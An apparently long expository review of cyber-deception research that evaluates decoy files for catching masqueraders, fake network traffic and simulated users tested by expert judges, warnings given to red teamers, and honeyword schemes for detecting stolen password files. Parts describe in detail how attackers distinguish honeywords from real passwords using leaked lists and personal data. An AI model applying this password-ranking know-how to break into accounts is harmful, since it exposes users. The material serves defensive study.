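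The malicious group averaged nine decoy touches each, the benign group 0.05 and the neutral group none. The benign figure can't be a correct average per person, because the group's ten people would then have made half a touch in total. It may be a misprint or an average over something other than people. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison, because the malicious group's average is so much higher.

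The malicious participants touched more decoys because they looked in the places where the decoys were, not only because they opened more files. They opened about 140 files every two minutes, compared with 40 in the benign group and 35 in the neutral one. That is only three or four times as many, which can't account for the difference in decoy touches.

People in the benign group were also using a colleague's account without permission, but they hardly ever set off an alarm. Decoys of this kind catch intruders who are looking for money or personal details, and may miss those who want something else.

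### The case for twenty

The results of the two main studies fit in one table:

| Decoys planted | Accidental touches by 13 owners in a week | Touches by 10 masqueraders in 15 minutes | Average time before a masquerader's first touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

Ben Salem recommends planting twenty decoys as the best trade-off. Ten caught everybody, but twenty cut the average detection time by two thirds. Adding more brought no further improvement, while false alarms kept rising.

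This reading of the table is reasonable, but another organization could read it differently. Going from ten decoys to twenty detects a thief 2.4 minutes sooner and triples the false alarms. That may be worth it if an alarm locks the computer automatically, since a thief can copy a lot in 2.4 minutes, but probably not if somebody has to investigate every alarm the next morning.

The number of decoys also changed together with their location, because each larger set kept the earlier decoys and added new ones in new folders. Only the set of 40 included the desktop folders Notes and Insurance, which were among the best places for decoys. Ben Salem notes that this may explain why everyone in that group touched at least five decoys, while the minimum in the other groups was one or two. Twenty decoys in different folders might have done better or worse than the twenty tested.

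### Location and content

A fake payment receipt in a desktop folder called Important caught 28 of a possible 30 masqueraders, since only the three larger sets of decoys included it. No owner in the first study accidentally touched a decoy in that location. Nine of the forty decoys caught nobody. Decoys in the Windows, Cookies and Backup folders caused false alarms and caught no masqueraders.

About 88 percent of the masqueraders' decoy touches came from browsing through folders, and 12 percent from a search tool. Many participants said they had avoided the search tools. The practical test that Bowen and colleagues proposed counts how often a decoy appears among the top search results, so a decoy could do well on it and still be in a folder that few masqueraders open.

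The laboratory setup may have encouraged browsing. Many participants first looked at the list of recently opened documents or the browser's bookmarks, and searched more widely when they found nothing useful there. Ben Salem had reset the list of recent documents before each session so that everyone would start from the same point. On a computer in daily use, a thief might use that list to go straight to the owner's real files and miss the decoys.

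The three decoys that masqueraders were most likely to open were all in desktop folders: the receipt in Important, a budget plan in Notes and medical test results in Insurance. Although the participants wanted money, they were more likely to open the test results than financial papers stored elsewhere. Ben Salem concludes that how conspicuous a decoy is matters more than how enticing it is.

That may well be true, but the experiment can't establish it, because each decoy stayed in one folder, so location and content varied together. The receipts come closest to a fair comparison. Two other decoys were payment receipts, one in a Receipts folder under My Documents and one on another drive, and neither did as well as the desktop decoys. But "Important" is a tempting name as well as an easy one to find, and someone looking for personal details would have good reason to open a folder called Insurance,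 whatever was in it.

A better experiment would move the same file from folder to folder and put different files in the same folder. Researchers can vary conditions this way even with real intruders. The study *Picky Attackers*, for example, ran 102 honeypots for four months and varied where they were located, how hard they were to break into and which files they held.

### Why believability came last

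Ben Salem ranks the properties of a decoy in order of importance for catching masqueraders:

1. Detectability
2. Conspicuousness
3. Enticingness
4. Non-interference and differentiability
5. Believability

Variability and shelf life (how long a decoy stays effective) have no fixed rank, because the importance of variability depends on how sophisticated the attacker is, and the importance of shelf life depends on the setting.

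Believability ranks last because the alarm goes off when a masquerader opens a decoy, before he can read it. He isn't authorized to use the computer at all, so opening the decoy is already evidence against him.

An insider using his own account may open hundreds of files in the course of his work, so opening a decoy proves very little. The defender has to wait until the insider does something with the contents, such as trying a password or sending the document out of the company. He won't do that if he can tell that the document is fake. Ben Salem therefore considers believability very important for catching insiders, and the ranking places it too low for that purpose.

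Neither study tested believability. Every decoy came from D3, so no group faced decoys with implausible text, and Ben Salem leaves the question to future work. Believability ranks last because of the argument about timing, and detectability ranks first because a decoy that doesn't trigger an alert is useless. Only the order of conspicuousness and enticingness comes from the masqueraders' choices, and that evidence has the weakness already described.

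The argument about timing is sound for the first decoy a thief opens, but less so for the second. If the first is an obvious fake, he may guess that there are others and leave. This matters if the defender doesn't act on a single touch. In *Bait and Snitch*, Voris and colleagues suggest that an organization could respond once the number of touches passes a threshold. This is a sensible way to ignore accidents, but it works only if the decoys are believable enough that the thief keeps opening them.

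### Would translation reduce the false alarms?

The translated decoys in *Lost in Translation* were partly a response to these accidents. Voris and colleagues accept that owners will open some decoys however carefully the decoys are placed, and hope that writing them in a foreign language will make the mistake rarer and less harmful.

A decoy written in a foreign language should save the owner some reading, but he sees the language only after opening the file, when Ben Salem's monitor has already raised the alarm. A foreign file name would warn him earlier, though it wouldn't stop a media player from opening the file. Translating decoys would reduce false alarms more if the defender ignored file openings and raised the alarm only when someone sent the text to a translation service.

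Voris and colleagues also measured how much of the original wording survived in the excerpts they translated back into English. The longest unbroken match averaged 12 percent of the excerpt's length after one translation and 7 percent after two, and further rounds made little difference. The share of words in common fell more steadily, from 80 percent after one round to 61 percent after five.

An article about the computer worm Stuxnet was the hardest to disguise, and was still the top search result after three rounds. The researchers suspect that its unusual vocabulary was partly responsible. If so, the English technical terms meant to tempt the thief also help him find the source. The paper proposes a user study modeled on Ben Salem's that would vary the amount of translation instead of the number of decoys.

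### A larger study

To reduce false alarms, Ben Salem combined decoys with a profile of how the owner normally searches for files. The profile alone flagged all of the masqueraders' activity, but it also flagged 1.12 percent of the two-minute periods of owners' activity, or about one every three hours. Also checking whether decoys were touched lowered this to 0.77 percent. If the periods were again two minutes long, that is still a false alarm roughly every four hours, which is far too many for most offices.

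The group later reported much better figures. In a study with 160 people, Voris, Song and colleagues (*Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling*, 2019) found that decoys did not interfere with normal activities. They also found that their system would detect an intrusion within 15 minutes with 95 percent accuracy and at most one false alarm per 40 hours of use.

Slides by Stolfo, Voris and Ben Salem (2014), in *Active Authentication*, apparently about the same study, show how they arrived at the 95 percent. The 160 people supplied about a week of ordinary activity each, and only 22 people played masqueraders. The system checks the user's behavior every three minutes. A 40-hour week has 800 such checks, so one false alarm a week means a false-alarm rate of 0.125 percent. With the system set that strictly, a single check catches a masquerader 51.46 percent of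 the time. The probability that he escapes five checks in a row is then

(1 − 0.5146)⁵ ≈ 0.027

This is below 5 percent, and five checks take 15 minutes.

The multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, and they probably aren't. A thief who goes straight to the browser's bookmarks may look harmless at every check, as Ben Salem's two slowest masqueraders might have done. In the extreme case, half of all thieves would trip every check and the other half would trip none. Each check would then catch about half of the thieves, and a full 15 minutes of checks would catch no more. The true figure could be anywhere from about 51 to 97 percent. Counting how many of the 22 simulated thieves the system caught in their 15 minutes would be a more direct measure, though 22 is a small sample.

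The slides also give a detection rate of 73 percent, but at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, which would be 16 false alarms in a 40-hour week. These figures are for the combined system, so they don't show how much the decoys contributed.

### Real attackers at Wichita State

The thieves in all of these studies were volunteers. In *Using decoy documents to detect masquerade attacks*, a master's thesis at Wichita State University, Berdychowski instead exposed a server with decoy documents to real hackers on the Internet, and concluded that honeyfiles can effectively complement traditional intrusion detection.

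In *Automated detection of masquerade attacks with AI and decoy documents*, Berdychowski and Salinas Monroy (2024) used data from that experiment to train programs that detect masquerade attacks with at least 98 percent accuracy. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the recorded sessions were attacks. If 98 of every 100 were, a program that labeled every session an attack would also be 98 percent accurate. A server set up to attract attackers also has no owner who opens the wrong file or plays music, so it can't produce realistic false alarms. Measuring those would require leaving decoys on computers that people use for real work, for much longer than a week.

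## Can expert judges tell decoys from the real thing?

An intruder who opens a decoy file sets off the alarm before he can judge it, but someone eavesdropping on a wireless network can record the traffic and study it for as long as he likes before taking the bait. In *Automating the Injection of Believable Decoys to Detect Snooping*, Bowen, Kemerlis and colleagues (2010) built decoys for such eavesdroppers by broadcasting fake network traffic that contained monitored passwords and other bait. They then asked experts to tell the fake traffic from the real. They called the experiment a Decoy Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's.

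### Editing a recording

A believable email session is hard to invent from nothing, so the Columbia program starts with a recording or a template. The journal version, *A System for Generating and Injecting Indistinguishable Network Decoys*, describes the steps more fully. The program splits the recording into separate connections and identifies each one, for example as an email download or a file transfer. It inserts the bait and changes names, addresses and dates to match an invented owner. It gives the fake computer its own network addresses and avoids contradictions such as a Linux computer that seems to be running Microsoft Outlook. Finally, it recombines the connections, and a small wireless router broadcasts them.

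For the test, people using five computers on a private network emailed each other, browsed the web and transferred files under made-up identities for about 15 minutes. The program made a decoy from each computer's traffic, and the researchers mixed the five decoys with the five originals. Fifteen judges then labeled each of the ten real or decoy. Most were PhDs or graduate students in network security, and the others were a member of the department's computing staff and someone from an antivirus company. They could use any analysis tool, and the researchers asked them to spend at least 15 minutes.

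On average, the judges were right 49.9 percent of the time. (That figure doesn't fit 150 answers, since 75 right would be 50.0 percent and 74 would be 49.3, so perhaps a judge skipped one of the computers.) Bowen and colleagues take this score as a sign that their decoys are indistinguishable from real traffic.

But every decoy was an edited copy of something a person had really done. The test therefore shows whether the editing left visible traces, and gives little evidence of whether a program could invent the traffic. On the campus network, the researchers used handmade templates instead of recordings for legal reasons. They concede that templates offer less variety, so the decoys in the test may have been more convincing than the ones they broadcast.

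### What 150 answers can rule out

If the judges were guessing, the standard error of their average would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) ≈ 0.041

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 42 to 58 percent. The result is good evidence that experts like these would be right less than 65 percent of the time on such decoys, but it doesn't rule out 55 percent.

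The calculation treats the 150 answers as independent, but they may not be, since a judge who believes in a false clue can apply it to all ten computers. If the correctness of one judge's answers has a correlation of 0.1, the 150 answers are equivalent to 150 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 79, independent answers, and the interval widens to between 39 and 61 percent. All the judges also saw the same five decoys, which is a small sample of what the program can produce, and adding more judges wouldn't make that sample any larger.

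The Columbia group later gave the task to 19 students in a network security class as graded homework. The students apparently spent much longer on it and were right 55 percent of the time, with an interval from about 48 to 62 percent. The researchers call both results statistically equivalent to guessing, but it is more accurate to say that neither rules out guessing. The students' result doesn't rule out a 60 percent success rate either.

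### Answering "decoy" when unsure

The first group of judges correctly identified the decoys more often than the real computers. After interviewing them, the researchers concluded that the judges had tended to answer "decoy" when unsure, so the difference may not mean that anything gave the decoys away.

Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell two things apart, from response bias, which is a preference for one answer. Suppose a judge calls 70 percent of the decoys fake, but also 70 percent of the real computers. He catches most of the decoys but has no sensitivity. He is right about 70 percent of the decoys and 30 percent of the real computers, which averages 50 percent, the same as guessing.

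Bias can also hide skill. Imagine a very suspicious judge who calls 99 percent of the decoys and 90 percent of the real computers fake. He is right only 54.5 percent of the time, which looks like guessing. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of decoys he calls fake, F is the share of real computers he calls fake, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For this judge, d′ is 2.33 − 1.28, or about 1.04. Someone with the same sensitivity and no bias would be right about 70 percent of the time. A group average of exactly 50 percent would still mean no sensitivity overall, because H and F would have to be equal. But if the judges were strongly biased, a result only a few points above 50, well within the margin of error here, could conceal a useful skill. The group's earlier paired experiment largely avoids this problem,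 since the attacker can't call both documents fake.

The even split between real and fake computers also raises a suspicious judge's score. On a network where one computer in twenty is a decoy, a judge who calls 70 percent of both the real and the fake computers fake would be right only 32 percent of the time, and would ignore most of the real ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that decoys might therefore deter knowledgeable attackers. That seems plausible, but the judges knew that there were decoys and lost nothing by dismissing a real computer. A snooper who has never heard of decoys would probably assume that everything is real. The students, who also knew about the decoys, did better on the real computers than on the fakes, so even people who expect decoys don't always lean toward calling computers fake.

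### One judge's clue

The first part of a network card's address identifies the manufacturer. The program assigned these addresses poorly, so some decoys seemed to have cards from obscure firms such as Shandong New Beiyang Information Technology. One judge noticed this and got seven of the ten computers right. The clue exposed only some of the decoys. If it had exposed three, for example, and he had guessed on the other seven computers, he would have got 6.5 right on average.

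Other judges also got seven right, but for reasons that turned out to be wrong. One relied on a feature of the destination addresses that the real traffic had too. If all fifteen judges had flipped coins, two or three would typically have scored seven or more. The researchers could tell that his discovery was real only because they had asked the judges for their reasons.

The group's average could look like guessing even if one judge had found a perfect clue. If one judge had labeled all ten computers correctly and the other fourteen had guessed, the group would have averaged 53 percent, which is within the margin of error. But that judge could write a short script to check for the clue and give it to every other attacker, so a defender should worry more about the best judge than the average one. Four of the students also found real flaws, including the odd manufacturers and a setting called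 the TCP window size, which the program got wrong. The researchers fixed both.

The judges had only a file with one kind of traffic, so a real eavesdropper on a live network might find clues they couldn't. He could compare several wireless access points, or notice that nobody nearby is using the one that seems busy. But he may not look for clues at all. The researchers expect most attackers to collect passwords in bulk with automated tools. When they broadcast decoys at the 2009 Defcon hacking conference, one fake login appeared on the "wall of sheep", where the staff display passwords they have intercepted, and someone in New Jersey logged in to a decoy Gmail account.

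### BotSwindler's simulated user

Some malware steals passwords by recording what people type. *BotSwindler*, by Bowen, Prabhu and colleagues, describes a program that catches such malware by imitating a computer user and typing decoy passwords for it to steal. The program controls a virtual computer from outside, where the malware can't easily detect it. Like the traffic generator, it relies on recordings, in this case of a real person's mouse movements and keystrokes. It changes their timing, includes typing mistakes and watches the screen so that it can wait for a page to load before typing.

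Twenty-five judges with security backgrounds watched ten videos, each under a minute long. The videos showed a person and the program each performing the same five tasks, such as logging in to PayPal or editing a document. The judges answered correctly about 46 percent of the time (interval roughly 40 to 52 percent). As in the traffic test, they were right more often about the fakes than about the real users, and the researchers again suspect that the judges chose "simulated" when unsure.

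Individual scores ranged from 0 to 90 percent. The zero may be more revealing, because if all 25 judges had been guessing, there would have been only about a 2 percent chance that any of them would get all ten wrong. Unless this judge handed in a blank form, he may have noticed a real difference and interpreted it backward. The judges disagreed about what the clues meant. When the user pressed the Tab key to move around a form, some thought it was a sign of a person and others a sign of a program. That clue was probably useless, since the program copies real users' habits. But if half the judges read a perfect clue correctly and half read it backward, they would average 50 percent, the same as guessing.

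Bowen and colleagues emphasize that nobody got all ten right, so an attacker who sees enough decoys should eventually believe one. Someone who recognizes each decoy with probability 0.9 has a 12 percent chance of recognizing twenty in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). This assumes the mistakes are independent, which they wouldn't be if the decoys shared a reliable clue.

The group also tested whether software could spot the fake typing. They trained two standard classification programs on recordings of 51 people typing the same password, and the programs did about equally well on real and simulated typing. An attacker would train the programs on both real and simulated typing, but the group used only real recordings, so the programs could learn to tell one person from another but not a person from the simulator.

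The decoys did not need to be very convincing to work on the malware. The researchers ran 116 samples of Zeus, a widely used password stealer, and received 14 alerts from decoy PayPal and Gmail accounts. Another 59 samples produced three alerts from decoy bank accounts. Many versions of Zeus no longer work because the servers that control them have shut down, so the absence of an alert does not necessarily mean that a sample detected the decoy.

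### Warning professional attackers

The judges in both tests knew that some of what they saw was fake. *The Tularosa Study*, an experiment by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, varied what participants were told. More than 130 professional red teamers, whom organizations hire to attack their networks, worked on a simulated company network with 50 real computers. Some participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered network scans almost exactly like real computers but rejected every attempt to log in or break in. Separately, the researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network.

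Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed a day's work by 123 of them:

| | Neither | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average successful exploits reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Average alerts for one common exploit against real computers | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
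| Participants seen copying valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The attackers clearly did worse when there were decoys, but not necessarily because they believed the decoys were real. The decoys doubled the size of the network, and nobody could break into the added computers. Fifty well-protected real computers might have wasted just as much time, but the experiment had no such comparison group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also ran many statistical tests and left out the nonsignificant results for lack of space, so the barely significant results deserve some caution.

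There is better evidence that the participants couldn't identify individual decoys. In the two groups with decoys, 52 percent of the commands that contained a network address contained a decoy's address. Half of the computers were decoys, so this is about what we would expect if they couldn't tell the difference. Only 35 percent of the data packets went to decoys, but that may be because a decoy stops responding after the initial scan. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he also called several real computers fake. He had received the warning, and said that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

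Still, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report that participants who faced decoys believed more strongly that there was deception on the network. Their belief averaged 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.19 among those who didn't face decoys. The warning made less difference, with averages of 3.21 for people who received it and 2.58 for those who didn't, and that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125). The decoys apparently made people suspicious of the network without helping them tell which computers to avoid.

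Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't. The researchers think the warned participants went looking for the deception. In an earlier pilot, a more specific warning to expect decoys slowed people down at first, so the wording may matter. The warned participants also scanned the decoys more, but only 11 of 30 triggered a login alarm, compared with 22 of 30 without a warning.

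Ferguson-Walter and colleagues see no evidence that the warning helped people avoid decoys. The warned group made fewer login attempts, but also fewer attempts to exploit real computers (see the table). This is what greater suspicion of everything would produce, without any improvement in telling real from fake. By another measure, warned participants were worse at avoiding decoys, choosing them as targets in a popular attack program 3.4 times on average, compared with 1.7 for the unwarned group. For a defender, the warning protects real computers but leads to fewer login alarms, which are stronger evidence of an attack than a scan is.

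The researchers found no statistically significant effect of a warning without decoys, though it may have influenced one participant, who had no decoys on the network but complained that the network "was filled with deception". They also point out that participants had one day for work that often takes a week or more, and faced no real consequences if they set off an alarm.

### Suspicion without decoys

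In *'It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You'*, Reeves and Ashenden looked more closely at how a warning affects an attacker's reasoning. They gave ten offensive-security professionals a map of a simulated network with 972 nodes, such as user accounts and computers. Each participant planned a route from accounts he already controlled to the administrators' group, explaining his reasoning aloud. The researchers then told him, falsely, that some nodes were decoys and asked him to plan again.

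Four of the ten couldn't offer a specific new route. The other six chose routes that averaged 7.7 nodes, up from 6.7, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.109). Also, no group planned twice without a warning, and people asked for a second route may choose a longer one because they have already used the best one.

The participants' comments are more informative. Before the warning, one participant thought an account with "default admin" in its name looked promising. Afterward, he said it might be "awfully tempting to a pen-tester" and he might avoid it. The account hadn't changed, so only his response bias had shifted. Others described checks that could improve their sensitivity, such as looking for an account's supposed owner on LinkedIn.

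These participants risked nothing by being wrong, but Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021) penalized mistakes in *Decoys in Cybersecurity*. Their 48 participants, who had passed a test of basic security knowledge, attacked a simulated network of 40 machines, half of them honeypots. They earned 100 points for stealing a file from a real machine and lost 100 for stealing one from a honeypot. For one group, the honeypots had typical giveaways, such as an outdated operating system, mostly empty or locked folders and only two running programs. For another, the honeypots looked like real machines. For the last group, the researchers also made the real machines look like honeypots.

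Both kinds of disguise led participants to attack honeypots more and steal more files from them. The attack counts are hard to interpret, because an exploit always worked on an ordinary honeypot but only 40 percent of the time on a disguised one. An attacker would need 2.5 tries on average instead of one, even if the disguise hadn't fooled him. The stolen files are better evidence, since participants lost points for each theft from a honeypot. Aggarwal and colleagues found no further benefit from disguising the real machines, but with 13 people in one group and 21 in the other, they could easily have missed a benefit.

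## Honeywords: decoy passwords and the flatness criterion

With fifteen judges and ten computers, it is hard to tell slight skill from luck. Passwords allow much larger tests, because hundreds of millions of real ones have leaked and a program can do the judging. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing decoy passwords, which they call honeywords, beside each user's real one, so that a thief who steals the whole collection doesn't know which to use.

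### The stolen file and the honeychecker

A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can't read the passwords, but he can hash guesses on his own computer and look for matches. Juels and Rivest cite research in which a billion guesses cracked 40 percent of passwords whose only requirement was to be eight characters long. With some hash functions, a single graphics card can test nearly three billion guesses a second. Once the thief finds a match, he can log in as that user, and nothing about the login looks unusual.

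With honeywords, the site stores several hashes for each user. Juels and Rivest recommend 20, one for the real password and 19 for honeywords, in random order. Nothing in the file marks the real one. A separate, well-protected computer called the honeychecker holds one number per user, which is the position of the real password in that user's list. A login then works like this:

1. The user types a password, and the site hashes it.
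2. If the hash isn't on the user's list, the site rejects the login as an ordinary mistake.
3. If the hash matches, say, the seventh entry, the site sends the honeychecker the username and the number 7.
4. The honeychecker compares 7 with the number it holds. If they match, the login succeeds. If they don't, someone has typed a honeyword, and the honeychecker raises an alarm.

Users never learn their honeywords, so an alarm suggests that someone has stolen and cracked the file. The site can then lock the account, make everyone choose a new password, or let the intruder into a fake system and watch him.

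The honeychecker accepts only two commands, one to set a user's number and one to check it, which makes it easier to secure. It never receives a password, so a thief who breaks into it alone gets only a list of small numbers. Even if the thief breaks into both machines, the passwords are at least as well protected as they would be without honeywords.

The scheme assumes that the thief copies the password file and leaves, and that he can't read the honeychecker. If he stays and alters the login program, he can record passwords as people type them. *Bernoulli Honeywords* (Wang and Reiter, 2022) describes an earlier design, Amnesia, that doesn't need a honeychecker. The site marks the password that last opened the account, and marks each of the others with some probability. If a thief logs in with a honeyword, the real password may lose its mark, and the site raises the alarm when the owner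 next uses it. The drawback is that the thief can use the account until then.

### What flatness means

Juels and Rivest define security with a game. The attacker receives a user's full list of k candidate passwords, already cracked, and either names the one he thinks is real or passes. A method of making honeywords is ε-flat if ε is the highest success rate any attacker can achieve when he guesses. ε can't be lower than 1/k, the success rate of random guessing. The method is perfectly flat if ε equals 1/k, and approximately flat if ε is only slightly higher.

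With 20 candidates and a perfectly flat method, the thief has a 5 percent chance of getting into an account and a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. His chance of getting into two accounts without an alarm is 0.05², or 1 in 400, and for three it is 1 in 8,000. If ε is 0.3, his chances are 30 percent for one account, 9 percent for two and about 0.2 percent for five. Even a poor method can therefore catch someone who wants many accounts. Juels and Rivest suggest that a 25 percent chance of an alarm per account might be enough. At that rate, a thief would get through ten accounts undetected only about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

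This multiplication assumes that every account is equally hard, but a thief can skip the hard ones. Suppose the real password is obvious for 1 percent of a site's million users, and the honeywords work perfectly for everyone else. A thief who guessed on every account would succeed about 6 percent of the time, which looks almost flat. But if he guessed only where the password was obvious, he could get into 10,000 accounts without setting off an alarm. A strict reading of the definition covers this case, because it counts only the accounts where the attacker chooses to guess, so such a method would have an ε close to 1. Experiments, however, usually report the average over all accounts.

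### Three ways to make honeywords

The simplest method keeps the start of the password and replaces the last few characters with random ones of the same type. For the password `BG+7y45`, a list of four might be:

`BG+7q03`, `BG+7m55`, `BG+7y45`, `BG+7o92`

There is no obvious reason to prefer the third. The method fails when the ending means something:

`57*flavors`, `57*flavrbn`, `57*flavctz`

Changing only the digits works better here. It might produce `42*flavors`, `57*flavors` and `18*flavors`, although anyone who remembers Heinz's "57 varieties" slogan could make a good guess at the real one. Juels and Rivest also mention a finding that people who put a single digit in a password choose 1 about half the time. If the candidates were `monkey0` to `monkey9`, a thief who always picked `monkey1` would be right about half the time instead of one time in ten.

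Another method is to draw honeywords from a password model, a program that imitates the statistics of real passwords. Juels and Rivest's simple model produced strings such as these:

`kebrton1`, `02123dia`, `a71ger`, `forlinux`, `pizzhemix01`

Many real passwords would blend in with this list, but `NewtonSaid:F=ma` would not. A physicist might well choose it, while the model would almost never produce it. The attacker's best strategy is to calculate, for each candidate x,

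R(x) = U(x) / G(x)

where U(x) is the probability that a user would choose x and G(x) is the probability that the generator would produce it. He then picks the candidate with the highest R. Suppose one user in ten million would choose `forlinux`, and the generator produces it once in five million tries. Its R is 0.5. If one user in a billion would choose the Newton password, and the generator would produce it once in a quadrillion tries, its R is a million. The attacker should pick the Newton password even though `forlinux` is a hundred times more popular. The model is flat only if R is the same for every candidate, which means that the generator has to copy users' habits exactly.

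A variant keeps the structure of the real password, so `mice3blind` (a word, a digit and another word) might become `gold5rings`. Both of these happen to come from well-known songs. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would more often give something like `lamp8chair`, and the real password would then stand out because it refers to a nursery rhyme.

The last method, called take-a-tail, changes how people choose passwords. The user proposes `RedEye2`, and the system tells her to add three random digits, such as 413. The list might then be:

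`RedEye2068`, `RedEye2413`, `RedEye2951`, `RedEye2730`

This is perfectly flat, because the system picked the real ending the same way as the fake ones. But the user has to remember three more digits. And if she keeps changing her password until she gets an ending she likes, such as 007, the ending is no longer random. Juels and Rivest point out that most sites prevent people from changing passwords that often.

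Perfect flatness doesn't require believable honeywords. If a system generates 20 strings by any method and then picks one at random to be the password, nothing in the list can show which one it picked. Flatness is difficult to achieve when the user has already chosen the password, because the system then has to imitate the user's choice.

Juels and Rivest recommend combining the two methods that let users keep their own passwords. A model makes a few base words, and the system then varies the digits in each, giving groups such as `abacad513` and `abacad941`, or `snurfle672` and `snurfle806`.

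### Ranking the candidates by popularity

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, tested these methods on 104 million passwords leaked from ten sites. Until then, the only support for the methods had been reasoning and a few examples. For each real password they generated 19 honeywords. Their basic attack looks up all 20 candidates in a list of leaked passwords and tries the most common one first.

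This works because changing a popular password at random rarely produces another popular one. At Dodonew, a Chinese shopping site, 1.44 percent of users had the password `123456`, but the tail method produced it as a honeyword for only 0.0057 percent of accounts. So when `123456` is on a list, it is the real password more than 99 percent of the time.

The table shows how often the attacker's first guess was right. A perfectly flat method would give 5 percent.

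| Method | Popularity ranking, average of ten sites | Best attack without personal data, Dodonew | Best attack with personal data, Dodonew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the tail | 32.6% | 49.0% | 62.3% |
| Keeping the structure | 29.3% | 43.9% | 67.9% |
| Hybrid | 32.0% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| Simple password model | 32.3% | 34.2% | 56.8% |

The stronger attacks in the middle column use password-cracking programs, which can estimate the popularity of a password that isn't on any leaked list. For the last column, the researchers also gave the attacker details such as the user's name and birthday. The program learns how often people use patterns such as a first name followed by a birth year, and then fills in the victim's details. An attacker who knows that the user is called John and was born in 1981 can easily pick out `john1981` as the likely real password.

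These figures favor the attacker in some ways. Wang and colleagues trained the basic attack on half of each site's passwords and tested it on the other half. They argue that this is realistic because many sites have leaked their passwords more than once. When they attacked Dodonew's tail-method honeywords with a sample from RockYou, an English-language site, the success rate fell from 38 to 18 percent, which is still more than three times the chance rate. An attacker without any other leak can count how often each candidate occurs in the stolen file, which gave a success rate of 33 percent.

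The results with personal data come from a single site, Dodonew, where about 51 percent of the users in the test had built their passwords from personal details. That was the highest share among the nine groups the researchers examined. On a hacker forum, the share was 13 percent. Personal data would probably help an attacker less there, so 57 to 68 percent isn't a good estimate for websites in general.

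### Starting with the easiest accounts

Wang and colleagues also measured how many accounts a thief can open if he starts with the easiest. He shouldn't simply look for the most popular candidate in the whole file. Suppose that the top candidate on one list has a popularity of 0.030 and the other nineteen have 0.029 each. On another list, the top candidate has 0.028 and the other nineteen have 0.001 each. The chance that the top candidate is real is roughly

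0.030 / (0.030 + 19 × 0.029) ≈ 5%

for the first account, and

0.028 / (0.028 + 19 × 0.001) ≈ 60%

for the second, so he should attack the second account first.

If the honeywords were perfectly flat, a thief limited to 10,000 failed logins would get into about 526 accounts, or one for every 19 failures. With this ranking, the attack got into at least 710,930 of the 8.1 million Dodonew test accounts, whichever of the four methods had produced the honeywords.

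A stricter limit on failed logins wouldn't necessarily have helped. The researchers also generated honeywords with a more sophisticated password model, which predicts each character from those before it. The attacker's average success rate was 26 percent, which is better for the defender than most of the rates in the table. Yet he opened 150,459 accounts before he hit a single honeyword, which is much more alarming for breach detection than the average.

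Wang and colleagues conclude that no adjustment can make random replacement flat, because no variation on `123456` is as popular as `123456`. Drawing honeywords from the same distribution as users' own choices would avoid this problem, but every model they tested was inaccurate somewhere, some on common passwords and others on rare ones. A simple mixture of three models did much better. Against it, an attacker's first guess was right 11 percent of the time, and the attacker opened 1,113 accounts for 10,000 failures. The researchers caution that a better attack might do more damage.

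### Honeywords that are too easy to guess

Popular honeywords also cause false alarms. If a site draws honeywords in the same proportions as Dodonew's real passwords, about 24 percent of accounts will have `123456` among their 19 honeywords (1 − 0.9856¹⁹ ≈ 0.24). Attackers constantly try common passwords on many accounts, so they would soon enter a honeyword, and the site would wrongly conclude that someone had stolen its password file.

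Blocking the most common passwords only partly prevents false alarms. In *How to Attack and Generate Honeywords*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2022) proposed better generators that use people's personal information. According to Wang and Reiter, even when the best of these generators blocked 100,000 common passwords, an attacker who had stolen nothing could still hit one of an account's honeywords within 100 guesses more than 6 percent of the time. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggested raising the alarm only after three honeywords had been entered, which reduces false alarms but also lets a real thief enter two without being detected.

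Someone who knows the real password, such as the user or anyone who has tricked her into revealing it, can trigger a false alarm even more easily. If the system makes 19 honeywords by changing two digits, there are only 99 possible variations, so a single guess has about a 19 percent chance of hitting a honeyword. Changing three digits reduces this to about 2 percent, but someone who could try 100 variations would still hit a honeyword about 87 percent of the time. Juels and Rivest's hybrid can ignore honeywords that closely resemble the real password, which prevents these false alarms but leaves fewer honeywords that can raise an alarm.

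False alarms are costly, because a site that believes its passwords have leaked has to investigate and make all its users choose new ones. Wang and Reiter cite an IBM estimate that detecting and escalating an average breach costs $1.24 million. Operators may also ignore warnings they don't trust. In the Tripwire study, researchers told 18 sites that someone had apparently stolen their passwords. Only a third replied. One said it would force users to change their passwords, and none notified its users.

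Wang and Reiter therefore give up on writing believable honeywords. In their scheme, every possible password except the real one has the same small probability p of being a honeyword, and a compact data structure stores the result in as little as 128 bits per account. The probability of a false alarm after ℓ different guesses is

1 − (1 − p)^ℓ

however much the attacker knows about the user. The researchers set p so that ten million guesses spread over several accounts would cause a false alarm at most 10 percent of the time. That makes about one password in 95 million a honeyword.

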